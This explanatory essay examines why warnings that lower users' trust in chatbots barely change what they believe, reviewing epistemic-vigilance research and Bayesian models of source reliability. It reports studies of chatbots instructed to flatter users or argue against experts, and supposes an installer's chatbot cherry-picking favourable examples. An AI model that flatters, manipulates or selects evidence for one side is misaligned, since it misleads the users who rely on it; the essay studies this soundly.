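# Why distrusting a conversational AI often fails to stop people adopting its claims

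## How listeners check what they are told

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks that listeners use to guard against misinformation from other people. Philosophers and psychologists developed the idea for human conversation, but people now also ask questions of conversational AI, systems built on large language models that answer in dialogue. The checks seem to work oddly with these systems, since a person can know that an AI is talking, rate it as not very trustworthy, and still adopt its view.

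Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, analysed answers from 2,610 people who had each talked to a chatbot about a real dispute of their own. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot was an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and less objective than participants without the banner did. But they were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

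The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. It lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero but is also not far from 0.11. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that trust and belief are wholly separate. It is better evidence that a warning can reduce users' trust in a chatbot while doing little to change their judgement, since the confidence interval extends to a fall of about 0.2 at most.

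### Why listeners check at all

The theory of epistemic vigilance comes from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*. They start from the different aims of listeners and speakers. The listener wants to learn something true and relevant, while the speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best to say whatever will produce it, true or not. Honest error is a smaller problem than deception. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things that we don't, so relying blindly on their competence would usually benefit us. But if listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by misleading them whenever their interests diverged, and at some point listening would no longer be worthwhile.

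Yet people talk to each other all the time, so Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to benefit on average. They also infer that the ability to check what others say evolved together with the ability to communicate. Their argument rests on the fact that communication has survived, not on observations of people checking, although psychologists have tested parts of the theory on children and adults. Its proponents call several of their own assumptions "rather speculative".

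Sperber and colleagues argue that a listener must already be vigilant to notice that something looks off, which counts against the view that people believe by default and begin to check only then. They suggest that any remark may set off two processes at once. One works out what the speaker means, on the assumption that it is worth believing, while the other assesses whether to believe it. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. We can trust strangers not to collide with us because everyone is watching everyone else's path, mostly without being aware of it, and pays closer attention when somebody staggers. People who are vigilant in this sense can still trust others a great deal, but not blindly.

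A slightly extended example from Sperber and colleagues shows why the two processes have to run side by side. Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara answers that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. To understand this as an answer, Andy has to entertain the claim that Steve has a girlfriend in New York before he can doubt it. Sperber and colleagues call this a "stance of trust" and insist that it is tentative, because the listener interprets the remark as if he were going to accept it but has not yet done so.

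### Judging the speaker

Source vigilance is the part of this checking in which listeners judge whom to believe. A reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent. Suppose Barbara tells Andy that Steve is in a relationship. She is competent if she actually has information about Steve's love life, perhaps from having dinner with him every week, and is not just guessing. She is benevolent, in the limited sense meant here, if she means to share what she knows. But if Andy has been trying to pair Steve off with his cousin and Barbara thinks this is a terrible idea, she has a motive for saying that Steve is taken whether or not he is, however well she knows him.

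Both conditions vary with the topic and the occasion. To borrow another of their examples, Joan may be a good authority on Japanese prints, but a worse one when she is selling a print herself. Ideally, a listener would decide how much to trust a speaker on each topic and occasion separately. That takes a lot of mental work, so people commonly rely on a general impression of how trustworthy somebody is.

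### Judging the message

Listeners use content vigilance to decide what to believe, and they can do so with little regard to the speaker's character. They can accept a logical proof from a liar and reject a blatant falsehood from a friend. Most claims fall between these extremes, and listeners have two methods for checking them.

Coherence checking compares the claim with what the listener already believes. Andy thinks Steve is single. Since he needed that belief to make sense of Barbara's remark, it is already active in his mind, and the conflict comes to light at almost no extra cost. What happens next depends on how much he trusts her and how firmly he holds the belief:

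- If he thinks Barbara unreliable, he can reject the claim and keep his belief.
- If she is clearly in a position to know, and he had only a vague impression, he corrects the impression and moves on.
- If he is confident about both, he has to give up something, either some of his faith in Barbara or some of his faith in his own view. Choosing between them typically takes conscious thought.

So the listener considers the speaker again when there is a contradiction to resolve. But this method uses only the few beliefs that comprehension has activated, a tiny part of what Andy knows. If he once heard that Steve's firm has an office in New York, but the conversation doesn't bring it to mind, the memory won't help him check the claim. And if a listener knows nothing relevant, the claim has nothing to contradict. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*,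 makes the same point about students who learn from AI, who can evaluate claims only against what they already believe.

The other method, argument evaluation, is to judge whether the reasons offered support the conclusion. Barbara expects Andy to doubt her, so she mentions the visits and leaves him to infer that Steve has a girlfriend. If he does, he accepts the conclusion because it would explain the visits. He doesn't have to trust Barbara for that step, but if he hadn't noticed the visits himself, he would probably have taken her word for them. An argument moves the need for trust from the conclusion to the premises, which a doubtful listener may be much readier to accept.

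### A speaker with facts missing

Suppose Andy takes a question of this kind to a chatbot. A large language model generates its answer by predicting, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next, using patterns from an enormous body of writing. Andy cannot judge it in several of the ways he judges Barbara. It has no reputation among his friends to lose, it has no visible interest in what he believes (though the company that runs it may have one), and he cannot trace its answer back through a chain of people to somebody who knew. The chain matters because, as Sperber and colleagues argue, confidence in a report should shrink as the chain behind it gets longer.

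In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) builds a hypothesis on these gaps. Vigilant listeners look for reasons to doubt a speaker, so they may not question one who gives them none of the usual reasons, especially if they mistake a fluent and helpful manner for knowledge and good will. This is conjecture, and it mainly concerns source vigilance. Even without the missing facts, Andy can still compare the answer with what he knows or weigh the reasons in it.

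### Trust, reliance and influence

Whether the checks have worked depends on what the listener ends up believing. Researchers have often measured something else as a proxy for this belief, so three quantities are worth distinguishing.

Perceived trustworthiness is how reliable and honest people say the AI is, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. Influence is the change that contact with the AI makes to a belief, attitude or decision. Someone who follows advice that matches what they were going to do anyway has relied on the AI without being influenced by it. The AI can also influence people who don't rely on it, for example by making them less sure of an opinion that they still act on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add the case of a person who doesn't trust a system highly but has to use it.

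*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured how people rated an AI assistant, how far it persuaded them and whether they relied on it, all in one experiment. The 407 participants read about a flood barrier for a fictional city and an expert assessment recommending that the city set money aside for the risks. They approved or rejected this budget, chatted with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The study measured persuasion as a shift in participants' confidence in the experts, and reliance as a changed decision. In every version of the experiment, most participants who had first approved the budget later rejected it. A warm tone, or explanations fitted to the participant's job or hobbies, made the assistant less persuasive when used alone but had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants who described themselves as knowledgeable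 about AI rated the assistant's competence lower than others did, but relied on it more.

Trust still predicted both persuasion and reliance in that experiment, but the link between trust and behaviour is generally weak. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) averaged the correlations that earlier researchers had reported between people's trust in automated systems and their dependence on them. The mean was .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from a group of six people. A published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found a low average correlation.

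Much of that evidence concerns alarms and other decision aids, which don't converse. Newer results for AI advice are higher but vary. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists relied on an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers on a trust scale had a correlation of .425 with agreement with the AI's recommendations, which is about 18% of the variation. An association of that size shouldn't be dismissed, but it is far too weak for a trust questionnaire to replace a measure of what people do.

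Trust and reliance are probably only loosely linked in part because people use sources for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI, yet often asked the AI because it was always available and they did not risk looking foolish. Their choice of whom to ask does not show how much of the answer they believed. Correlations between trust and reliance also compare more trusting people with less trusting ones, so they cannot establish how a person's reliance would change if that person's trust fell.

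### Discernment

The right measure of a listener's filter is discernment, which means accepting true claims more than false ones. How much an AI influences someone is not a good measure on its own, because much of what an AI tells people is true. A person who accepts fewer claims of every kind has become more sceptical, but may be no better at telling true claims from false ones.

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 90 of them true, and a user accepts 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. The user then has 72 true beliefs and 8 false ones. A warning that halves acceptance of all claims leaves 36 true beliefs and 4 false ones. The user has lost half of the useful information, and one accepted claim in ten is still false. A check that halved acceptance of only the false claims would leave 72 true beliefs and 4 false ones.

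Kubsch describes this checking with two terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person's evaluation separates sound output from unsound, and the criterion is how readily the person trusts in general. The two can vary independently, and both can be seen in data on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 303 effect sizes from experiments with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, so their errors leaned towards doubt. For readers like these, a general call for more suspicion would worsen that bias.

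With AI advice, counting only how often people give in can hide the whole result. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an AI assistant, and then answer again. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with an assistant that had always been right 67% of the time, and with one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. Average each pair and the rates are 44% and 43%. People yielded to the AI about equally often in both arrangements, but only with feedback could they tell the good adviser from the bad one. (Strictly, this is discernment between advisers, which is not quite the same as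 discernment between claims.)

There is an objection to scoring people this way. Kubsch holds that readers judge well when they trust a claim that nothing they know gives them reason to doubt, even if the claim turns out to be false. That seems right as a judgment of the reader, but a filter is supposed to keep false beliefs out, and it has failed to do so even when the reader is blameless.

The more practical difficulty is that researchers can measure discernment only if they know which claims are correct. Nobody knows which people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues were in the right about their quarrels, and Yazan and colleagues wrote their flood scenario so that neither the experts nor the assistant had the correct answer. Experiments like these can measure how much people changed their views. If a warning makes people change their views less, they may be filtering claims better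 or only doubting them more.

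## Evidence that people check human speakers

Most experiments on human speakers avoid this difficulty because the researchers make up the claims and so know which are true. In a typical experiment, a child hears one of two women call a brush a plate, then hears the two women give different names to an unfamiliar object. These experiments are artificial, but they show whether a speaker's mistakes or bad intentions make listeners less likely to accept what she says next.

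### Whether people believe first and check later

If listeners are vigilant in the way Sperber and colleagues describe, they must be able to understand a claim without believing it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, argued that they can't. They contrasted two accounts of belief. On the Cartesian account, the mind holds a new idea neutrally and then marks it as true or false. On the Spinozan account, to understand an idea is already to accept it, and marking it as false takes an extra step. Gilbert and colleagues compared the Spinozan mind to a library that tags only fiction, where a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone reads and tags it.

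The two accounts predict the same beliefs when people have time to finish checking, so the researchers interrupted the checking. Thirty-five students read nonsense statements, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", presented as translations from Hopi. The word "true" or "false" followed most statements. Sometimes a tone sounded just after this verdict, and the student had to press a button. In a later memory test, the interruption made little difference to true statements, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without it and 58% with it. For false statements, the figure dropped from 55% to 35%, and students more often remembered them as true.

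Gilbert and colleagues then asked whether people could protect themselves by expecting falsehood. Participants watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the happiness was real or faked. Distraction cut correct recall of the fakes from 65% to 35%, and knowing in advance didn't help. But the analysis covered only 18 people, each of whom saw one distracted fake with advance notice and one without, which is far too little data to show that warning people in advance is useless.

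False statements can also affect decisions. In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) had participants sentence criminals after reading reports in which false statements were printed in red. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, readers who also had to search for a digit on the screen recommended 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made the crime look worse. The gap was much smaller for readers without the extra task, who recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

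Full attention may protect people less than those figures suggest. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the sentencing experiment so that the falsehoods came from a particular speaker. Their 74 participants listened to crime reports read by a man and a woman, and knew from the start which of the two was giving false information. They still judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements made the crime look worse. The gap was 0.57 standard deviations among people who only listened and 0.48 among people who also had to count verbs, so distraction had no detectable effect. In another experiment, the bias was much weaker when the statements came as a list. People may find it harder to discard one speaker's statements when those statements fit into a story.

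Critics have mainly disputed the inference from these results to the claim that understanding is believing. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out that only some statements are informative when false. If it is false that a man is liberal, we can conclude that he is conservative and remember that. If it is false that he walks barefoot to work, we have learned almost nothing about him. They found the effect of interruption only for statements like the second, and the twyrin statement is an extreme case, since learning that a twyrin isn't a doctor tells us almost nothing about what it is. The effect also depends on plausibility. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were implausible, people mistook true ones for false more often than false ones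 for true, the reverse of the original error.

A person who remembers a statement but has forgotten the verdict may also guess "true" because most of what people say is true. Street and Kingstone (2016) found that distraction produced more "true" answers when participants had to choose between true and false, but not when they could also answer "unsure". Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people claims about invented products, most with a badge marking them true or false and some with none. On the Spinozan account, people should remember "true" badges less well, because the mind would store a claim marked true just like an unchecked one. Participants remembered both badges equally well, whether most of the claims they saw were true or most were false. Nadarevic and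 Bell did not distract anyone, so they tested only how people store verdicts without interruption.

The Spinozan account still has defenders. *Belief*, a recent philosophical essay, points out that people later reason from information they accepted while distracted. But the strict version, on which nobody can understand a claim without believing it, looks doubtful. Rejecting it would not change the result of the experiment by Pantazi and colleagues, whose participants knew which speaker was unreliable and were swayed by that speaker anyway.

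### How children choose whom to believe

Much of the evidence that listeners track who is reliable comes from small children. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, introduced children to two speakers, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who got them wrong. The speakers then gave conflicting names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate speaker and to adopt her name for the object, but three-year-olds did not. Both age groups trusted a speaker who knew the names over one who admitted not knowing them.

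In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) varied how often each speaker was right. They also made the two speakers easier to tell apart, partly by referring to them by shirt colour. With this help three-year-olds succeeded too, but only when one speaker had made no mistakes. The table gives the share of choices in which children adopted the more accurate speaker's name for a new object. Guessing would give 50%.

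| How often the two speakers had been right | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

Three-year-olds apparently distrusted anyone who had made a single mistake, so they couldn't choose between a speaker who was usually right and one who was always wrong. Some of them complained that both speakers were "not very good". Four-year-olds were more forgiving. In a second experiment, with speakers who were right 75% and 25% of the time, they still tended to adopt the names used by the more accurate speaker, although they didn't especially prefer to ask her.

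Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that children as young as three still chose the accurate speaker up to a week later. The preference for accurate speakers is also fairly robust across laboratories. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) pooled 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds and found medium to large effects in favour of the knowledgeable speaker. But children also respond to other things they notice about people. Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, put the median preference for adopting an accurate speaker's answers at 0.61 standard deviations at age three and 0.96 at age four. In experiments where social characteristics also came into play, the median was −0.17, so the advantage of having been right had disappeared.

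All these children could notice the mistakes only because they already knew what a brush was. They then used the speaker's record on brushes and spoons to decide whether to believe the speaker about an object they didn't know. This is a sensible way to judge claims they couldn't check, but it only works for a listener who can check at least some of what the speaker says.

### Speakers who mean to deceive

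A speaker can also know the truth and hide it, which children learn to guard against later and less evenly. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred a kind speaker's claims to a mean speaker's, but children didn't understand until about four that what a known liar said was false. At around four, they also began to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years.

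Before that age children can be very trusting. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward (1999) in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls while an adult pointed to the empty one. The children heard that the adult was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they lost. They played ten times and saw each time where the sticker had been, but the youngest never learned to pick the bowl the adult wasn't pointing to.

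Mascaro and Morin think this happens because three-year-olds don't expect people to deceive them, not because they have poor self-control. They note that children of this age readily reject a confident adult's claim when it contradicts what they can see. A later experiment also suggests that the difficulty has something to do with pointing. In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, Mascaro and Sperber (2019) had a malevolent informant mark the empty box with a signal the children had never seen used. Three- and four-year-olds learned to avoid the marked box, so they could use a misleading signal when they weren't already in the habit of trusting it.

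In *Epistemology for Beginners*, Mascaro and Morin suggest that children grow warier at about five because they spend more time with other children, who are more likely than parents to deceive them in harmful ways. If that is right, people adjust their vigilance to the speakers they usually deal with, and may be slow to adjust it when they meet a new kind of speaker. However, the hypothesis is about child development, and nobody has tested it on adults in that situation.

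### How adults treat experts, witnesses and liars

Adults give some weight to who is speaking. Pornpitakpan (2004) reviewed five decades of research on persuasion and concluded that credible sources generally persuade people more than less credible ones do, although the size and even the direction of the difference vary with the message and the audience. This is evidence that people consider the source, but not necessarily that they can tell true claims from false ones, since they may also believe experts more when the experts are wrong.

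In at least one experiment, distrusting a speaker seems to have made people think harder about the argument, which is more useful than rejecting whatever the speaker says. In *Beware of vested interests*, Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez asked people to judge logical arguments that came from either a respected member of the community or a corrupt local politician. People were better at spotting the invalid arguments when the politician made them, and not detectably worse at recognising the valid ones.

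Adults also consider whether a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but after learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure one more credible. Both had made the same kind of error, but the confident witness had also overestimated how much she knew.

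MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from two further experiments that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn the speaker's calibration, meaning how well her confidence matches her accuracy. Using calibration takes effort, however. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), five- and six-year-olds took account of a speaker's confidence and accuracy but not her calibration, and adults who had to do another task at the same time also had trouble using it. Listeners therefore give a confident speaker the benefit of the doubt until they learn of an error, and busy listeners may continue to do so afterwards.

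People are much worse at telling whether someone is lying when they have only that person's face, voice and words to go on. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that the judges were right 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. According to Mascaro and Morin, professionals and people judging someone they know well also do poorly.

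### Whether vigilance keeps speakers honest

In *The evolution of testimony* (2013), the philosopher Kourken Michaelian disputes Sperber and colleagues' claim that communication survives because listeners are vigilant. He argues that people are too bad at detecting deception for that to be the explanation. In his view, what others tell us is mostly reliable because speakers are mostly honest, and listeners' vigilance adds little.

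Sperber replied in the same year with *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, whose title summarizes his argument. If people are honest partly because lying is risky, their honesty is not an explanation separate from hearers' vigilance. The frequency of lies therefore can't settle whether hearers are vigilant, just as a low number of burglaries at a shop with good locks doesn't show that the locks do nothing.

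The answer is good as far as it goes, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would fit both frequent lying that listeners catch and almost no lying. Sperber's account also doesn't easily explain the behavior of three-year-olds, whom Mascaro and Morin describe as honest as well as trusting because they rarely mislead an opponent in a game, even when a lie would win it. If these children don't yet think of lying as an option, fear of a vigilant opponent is unlikely to explain their honesty. Perhaps honesty starts as a habit, and vigilance helps maintain it once children discover that lying can benefit them.

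The communication researcher Timothy Levine goes further than Michaelian. According to his truth-default theory (2014), people passively assume others are honest and do not even consider deception until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a contradiction in the story, a clash with known facts or a tip from a third person. Levine thinks this default serves people well because most communication is honest. American adults report telling fewer than two lies a day. If nine statements in ten were true, someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time, whereas the judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, at their usual rates, would be right only about 60%.

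Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the original paper on epistemic vigilance, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are stubborn rather than gullible. In his account, propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail, and the falsehoods that do spread tend to suit what the audience already thinks. He also reverses Gilbert's view, arguing that people need vigilance to accept surprising information from others at all. If something disabled it, they would fall back on their own opinions and believe less.

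Levine and Mercier disagree about the starting point, but less about what later changes listeners' minds. Both expect listeners to react to a conflict of interest or a claim that doesn't fit the facts, rather than to catch liars by watching their faces. Lie-detection experiments usually remove this information, since the judge sees a stranger for a minute and knows nothing about the stranger's interests. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against detecting lies by watching the speaker, but weak evidence about vigilance in general.

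### A speaker with no record and no visible motive

Under Levine's theory, a first-time chatbot user has no reason for suspicion and will believe the answer unless it contradicts something they know. Under Mercier's, a user with no reason to trust the chatbot will keep their own opinion unless the answer fits it or comes with good reasons. The two predictions differ most when the user has no prior opinion, because then even a stubborn person has little to hold on to.

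The experiments on children and witnesses suggest that users will judge a chatbot by the answers they can check and extend that judgment to the answers they can't. If it is right about everything they already know, they will trust it on things they don't, which is reasonable only if it is about equally reliable on both. The experiments also suggest that users who catch it in a confident mistake will lose more trust in it than they would after a hesitant one, provided they are paying attention.

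Different warnings should also have different effects. A notice that the speaker is an AI reveals neither an error nor a motive, so it gives a vigilant listener little reason to check what the AI says. A notice that somebody has instructed the AI to persuade does reveal a motive, which on Levine's theory should be enough to make people start checking. But the results of Pantazi and colleagues suggest that even this warning may have a limited effect, because their participants knew exactly which voice to disregard and still could not fully disregard it.

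The disagreement between Michaelian and Sperber also matters for chatbots. If Sperber is right, human speakers are honest partly because they face consequences if they are caught lying. The company behind a chatbot may lose customers over its errors, but only the errors that customers notice. If Michaelian is right, listeners always filtered out few false claims themselves, and how much truth people get from a chatbot will depend mostly on how its developers have built it.

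## What distrust of a speaker should do to belief

The participants in the experiment by Pantazi and colleagues knew whom to disregard, but chatbot users seldom do. They suspect the chatbot may be wrong, or that the company behind it wants to sell them something, and it isn't obvious how much of the answer they should then believe. According to a standard that philosophers and psychologists have based on probability theory, a listener who distrusts a speaker can still be right to adopt the speaker's conclusion, but only under certain conditions.

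### A speaker's bare word

Suppose Andy wants to know whether heat pumps are cheaper to run than gas boilers in houses like his. Going by what he has read, he puts the probability at 0.3. He asks a chatbot, which answers yes and gives no reason.

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this situation. A reliable speaker always tells the truth. An unreliable speaker gives an answer that has nothing to do with the truth, as if tossing a coin (possibly a biased one). Andy doesn't know which kind he is dealing with, so he needs three numbers:

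- h, the probability he gave the claim beforehand;
- r, the probability that the chatbot is reliable on this topic;
- a, the probability that it would answer yes anyway if it were unreliable.

If the claim is true, a reliable chatbot is certain to answer yes and an unreliable one does so with probability a, so Andy hears a yes with probability r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable chatbot answers yes, and the probability is (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives his new belief:

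P(claim is true, given the yes) = h[r + (1 − r)a] / (h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a)

Let a be 0.5. If Andy trusts the chatbot, with r at 0.8, his belief should rise from 0.3 to about 0.79. If he distrusts it, with r at 0.2, his belief should rise only to 0.39. Distrust should greatly reduce the effect of a bare assertion, but his belief still rises a little because the chatbot might know what it is talking about. A small rise can also change a decision. An equally distrustful person who started at 0.45 would end at 0.55, and an experiment that counted changed decisions would count them as having yielded to a source they distrusted, although they had done nothing wrong.

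The same calculation is easier in odds. A probability of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, and evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the chatbot's yes, the ratio is 1 + r/((1 − r)a), which is 9 for the trusted chatbot and 1.5 for the distrusted one. The ratio depends on a as well as r, so the table gives Andy's new belief for different values of both.

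| Trust in the chatbot (r) | Unreliable chatbot would rarely answer yes (a = 0.1) | Even chance (a = 0.5) | Would usually answer yes (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A distrusted chatbot can be fairly convincing, then, when it gives an answer that it would be unlikely to give unless it were true. Andy should give more weight to a gas supplier's chatbot recommending a heat pump than to a heat pump installer's chatbot doing so.

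Real speakers don't toss coins, but Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend the assumption as a way to represent the listener's ignorance, since we usually have little idea how an unreliable speaker arrived at an answer. More importantly, the assumption means that hearing a claim can never make the listener believe it less, because the worst speaker in this model is uninformative. In a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, a speaker can also be a systematic liar, whose "yes" is evidence that the answer is no.

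People sometimes respond as if they were dealing with a liar of this kind. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked participants to rate how convincing they found various claims from 0 to 10, then to rate them again after being told who the speaker was. One claim, that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Across all the topics, ratings rose by 1.84 points when the speaker was reliable and fell by 0.72 when the speaker was unreliable. In a repeat of the experiment with new participants, they rose by 2.23 and fell by 1.73.

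These falls suggest that people can distrust a speaker more than Bovens and Hartmann's model allows. But participants had first rated the claims with no speaker attached, and they may have assumed that someone sensible was making them. If so, part of the fall would come from dropping that assumption rather than from taking the addict's word as evidence that a claim was false.

### Reasons the listener can check

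Now suppose the chatbot also supports its claim by saying that a neighbour with the same kind of house switched to a heat pump last year and her bills fell. Andy calls her and she confirms it. Say that if heat pumps are generally cheaper in such houses, bills fall in 60% of the houses that switch (some have bad installers or leaky windows), and if they aren't, bills fall in 10%. The neighbour's experience then has a likelihood ratio of 6. Andy's odds go from 3:7 to 18:7, which raises his belief to 0.72.

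His trust in the chatbot does not affect this calculation. He would have reached 0.72 whether a heating engineer or a known liar had told him to call the neighbour.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why with an example about a slippery pavement. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it is running. If we know only that it is night, the probability that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the probability is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. An expert's opinion is evidence for a similar reason. True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to convince experts, so once we have the argument, the expert's agreement tells us nothing more about whether the claim is true.

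This holds fully only if the argument contains everything the speaker's opinion is based on. Suppose the chatbot's yes had a separate basis, such as engineering data it didn't mention. Andy should then count both the yes and the neighbour as evidence, and his belief would rise to 0.79 if he distrusted the chatbot and to 0.96 if he trusted it. Trust would matter again because he would be relying partly on the chatbot's word.

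The listener must also be able to follow the argument. To somebody who can't, Yudkowsky writes, a technical case is just impressive noises, and whether to believe it depends on who is making it. (A later section covers how well people judge the reasons an AI gives them.) He also concedes that authority always carries some weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and because judging the strength of a step in an argument may take decades of experience that the listener doesn't have.

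### Reasons the listener has to take on trust

Andy could check with his neighbour, but if the chatbot had described a house in another town, he would have had only its word that the house existed. Collins and colleagues distinguish these two roles of a speaker. A speaker's endorsement can itself be the evidence, as when a doctor tells us we have a disease, or the speaker can pass on evidence from elsewhere, as when the doctor reports a blood test.

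The model can be extended to cover distrust of the speaker by assuming that a reliable chatbot reports accurately on the distant house, while an unreliable one would tell such a story half the time, whatever had happened there. The story then raises Andy's belief to 0.58 if he trusts the chatbot, but only to 0.35 if he doesn't. Verifying the same fact raises his belief to 0.72.

More impressive evidence from a distrusted speaker shouldn't raise belief much. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show that when evidence comes through a partly reliable source, belief levels off short of certainty however strong the evidence would be if it were true. With r at 0.2, Andy's belief should stop at 0.39 even if the chatbot reports a study that would settle the question, because the study might not exist. This rule is useful for chatbots because they can produce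 a precise figure or a reference as easily as a vague remark, and a reference that nobody has looked up is no more reliable than the chatbot that gave it.

Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people combine speaker and evidence in this way. They had 97 sixth-form students read short dialogues and rate how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Depending on the version, there had been one experiment or fifty, and Dave had read this in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The source affected the students' ratings more than the number of experiments did, and stronger evidence raised the ratings more when it came from the better source.

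That is roughly what the students should have done, since Jimmy knew of the fifty experiments only through the email or the journal. But they were judging what should convince someone else, in a four-line dialogue that made the source obvious. The experiment doesn't show that people keep the source in mind when absorbed in their own conversations.

### Evidence that somebody has selected

Andy's 0.72 assumes that the neighbour's household was chosen at random, which calling her can't confirm. Suppose instead that the chatbot belongs to a company that installs heat pumps, and that it searched the records of ten similar houses for one where the bills had fallen. It would have shown him such a house if there were even one among the ten.

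If heat pumps are generally cheaper, it is almost certain to find one (the probability is 1 − 0.4^10, or 0.9999). But if they aren't, it still finds one with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.65. The likelihood ratio is no longer 6 but about 1.5, and Andy's belief should rise only to about 0.40. That is hardly more than he would get from the distrusted chatbot's bare word, even though the neighbour is real and her bills did fall. The more houses the chatbot can search, the less the one it shows is worth:

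| Houses searched | Likelihood ratio of one favourable house | Andy's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

At this point Andy should distrust the chatbot again, this time over its choice of example. He has checked what it said about the neighbour, but he still needs to know why he is hearing about her and not somebody else. Fact-checking an advocate's examples won't tell him how they were chosen. A system that can search very large amounts of text for favourable examples is in the position of the bottom row, so if it is looking for one side only, its true examples may provide almost no evidence.

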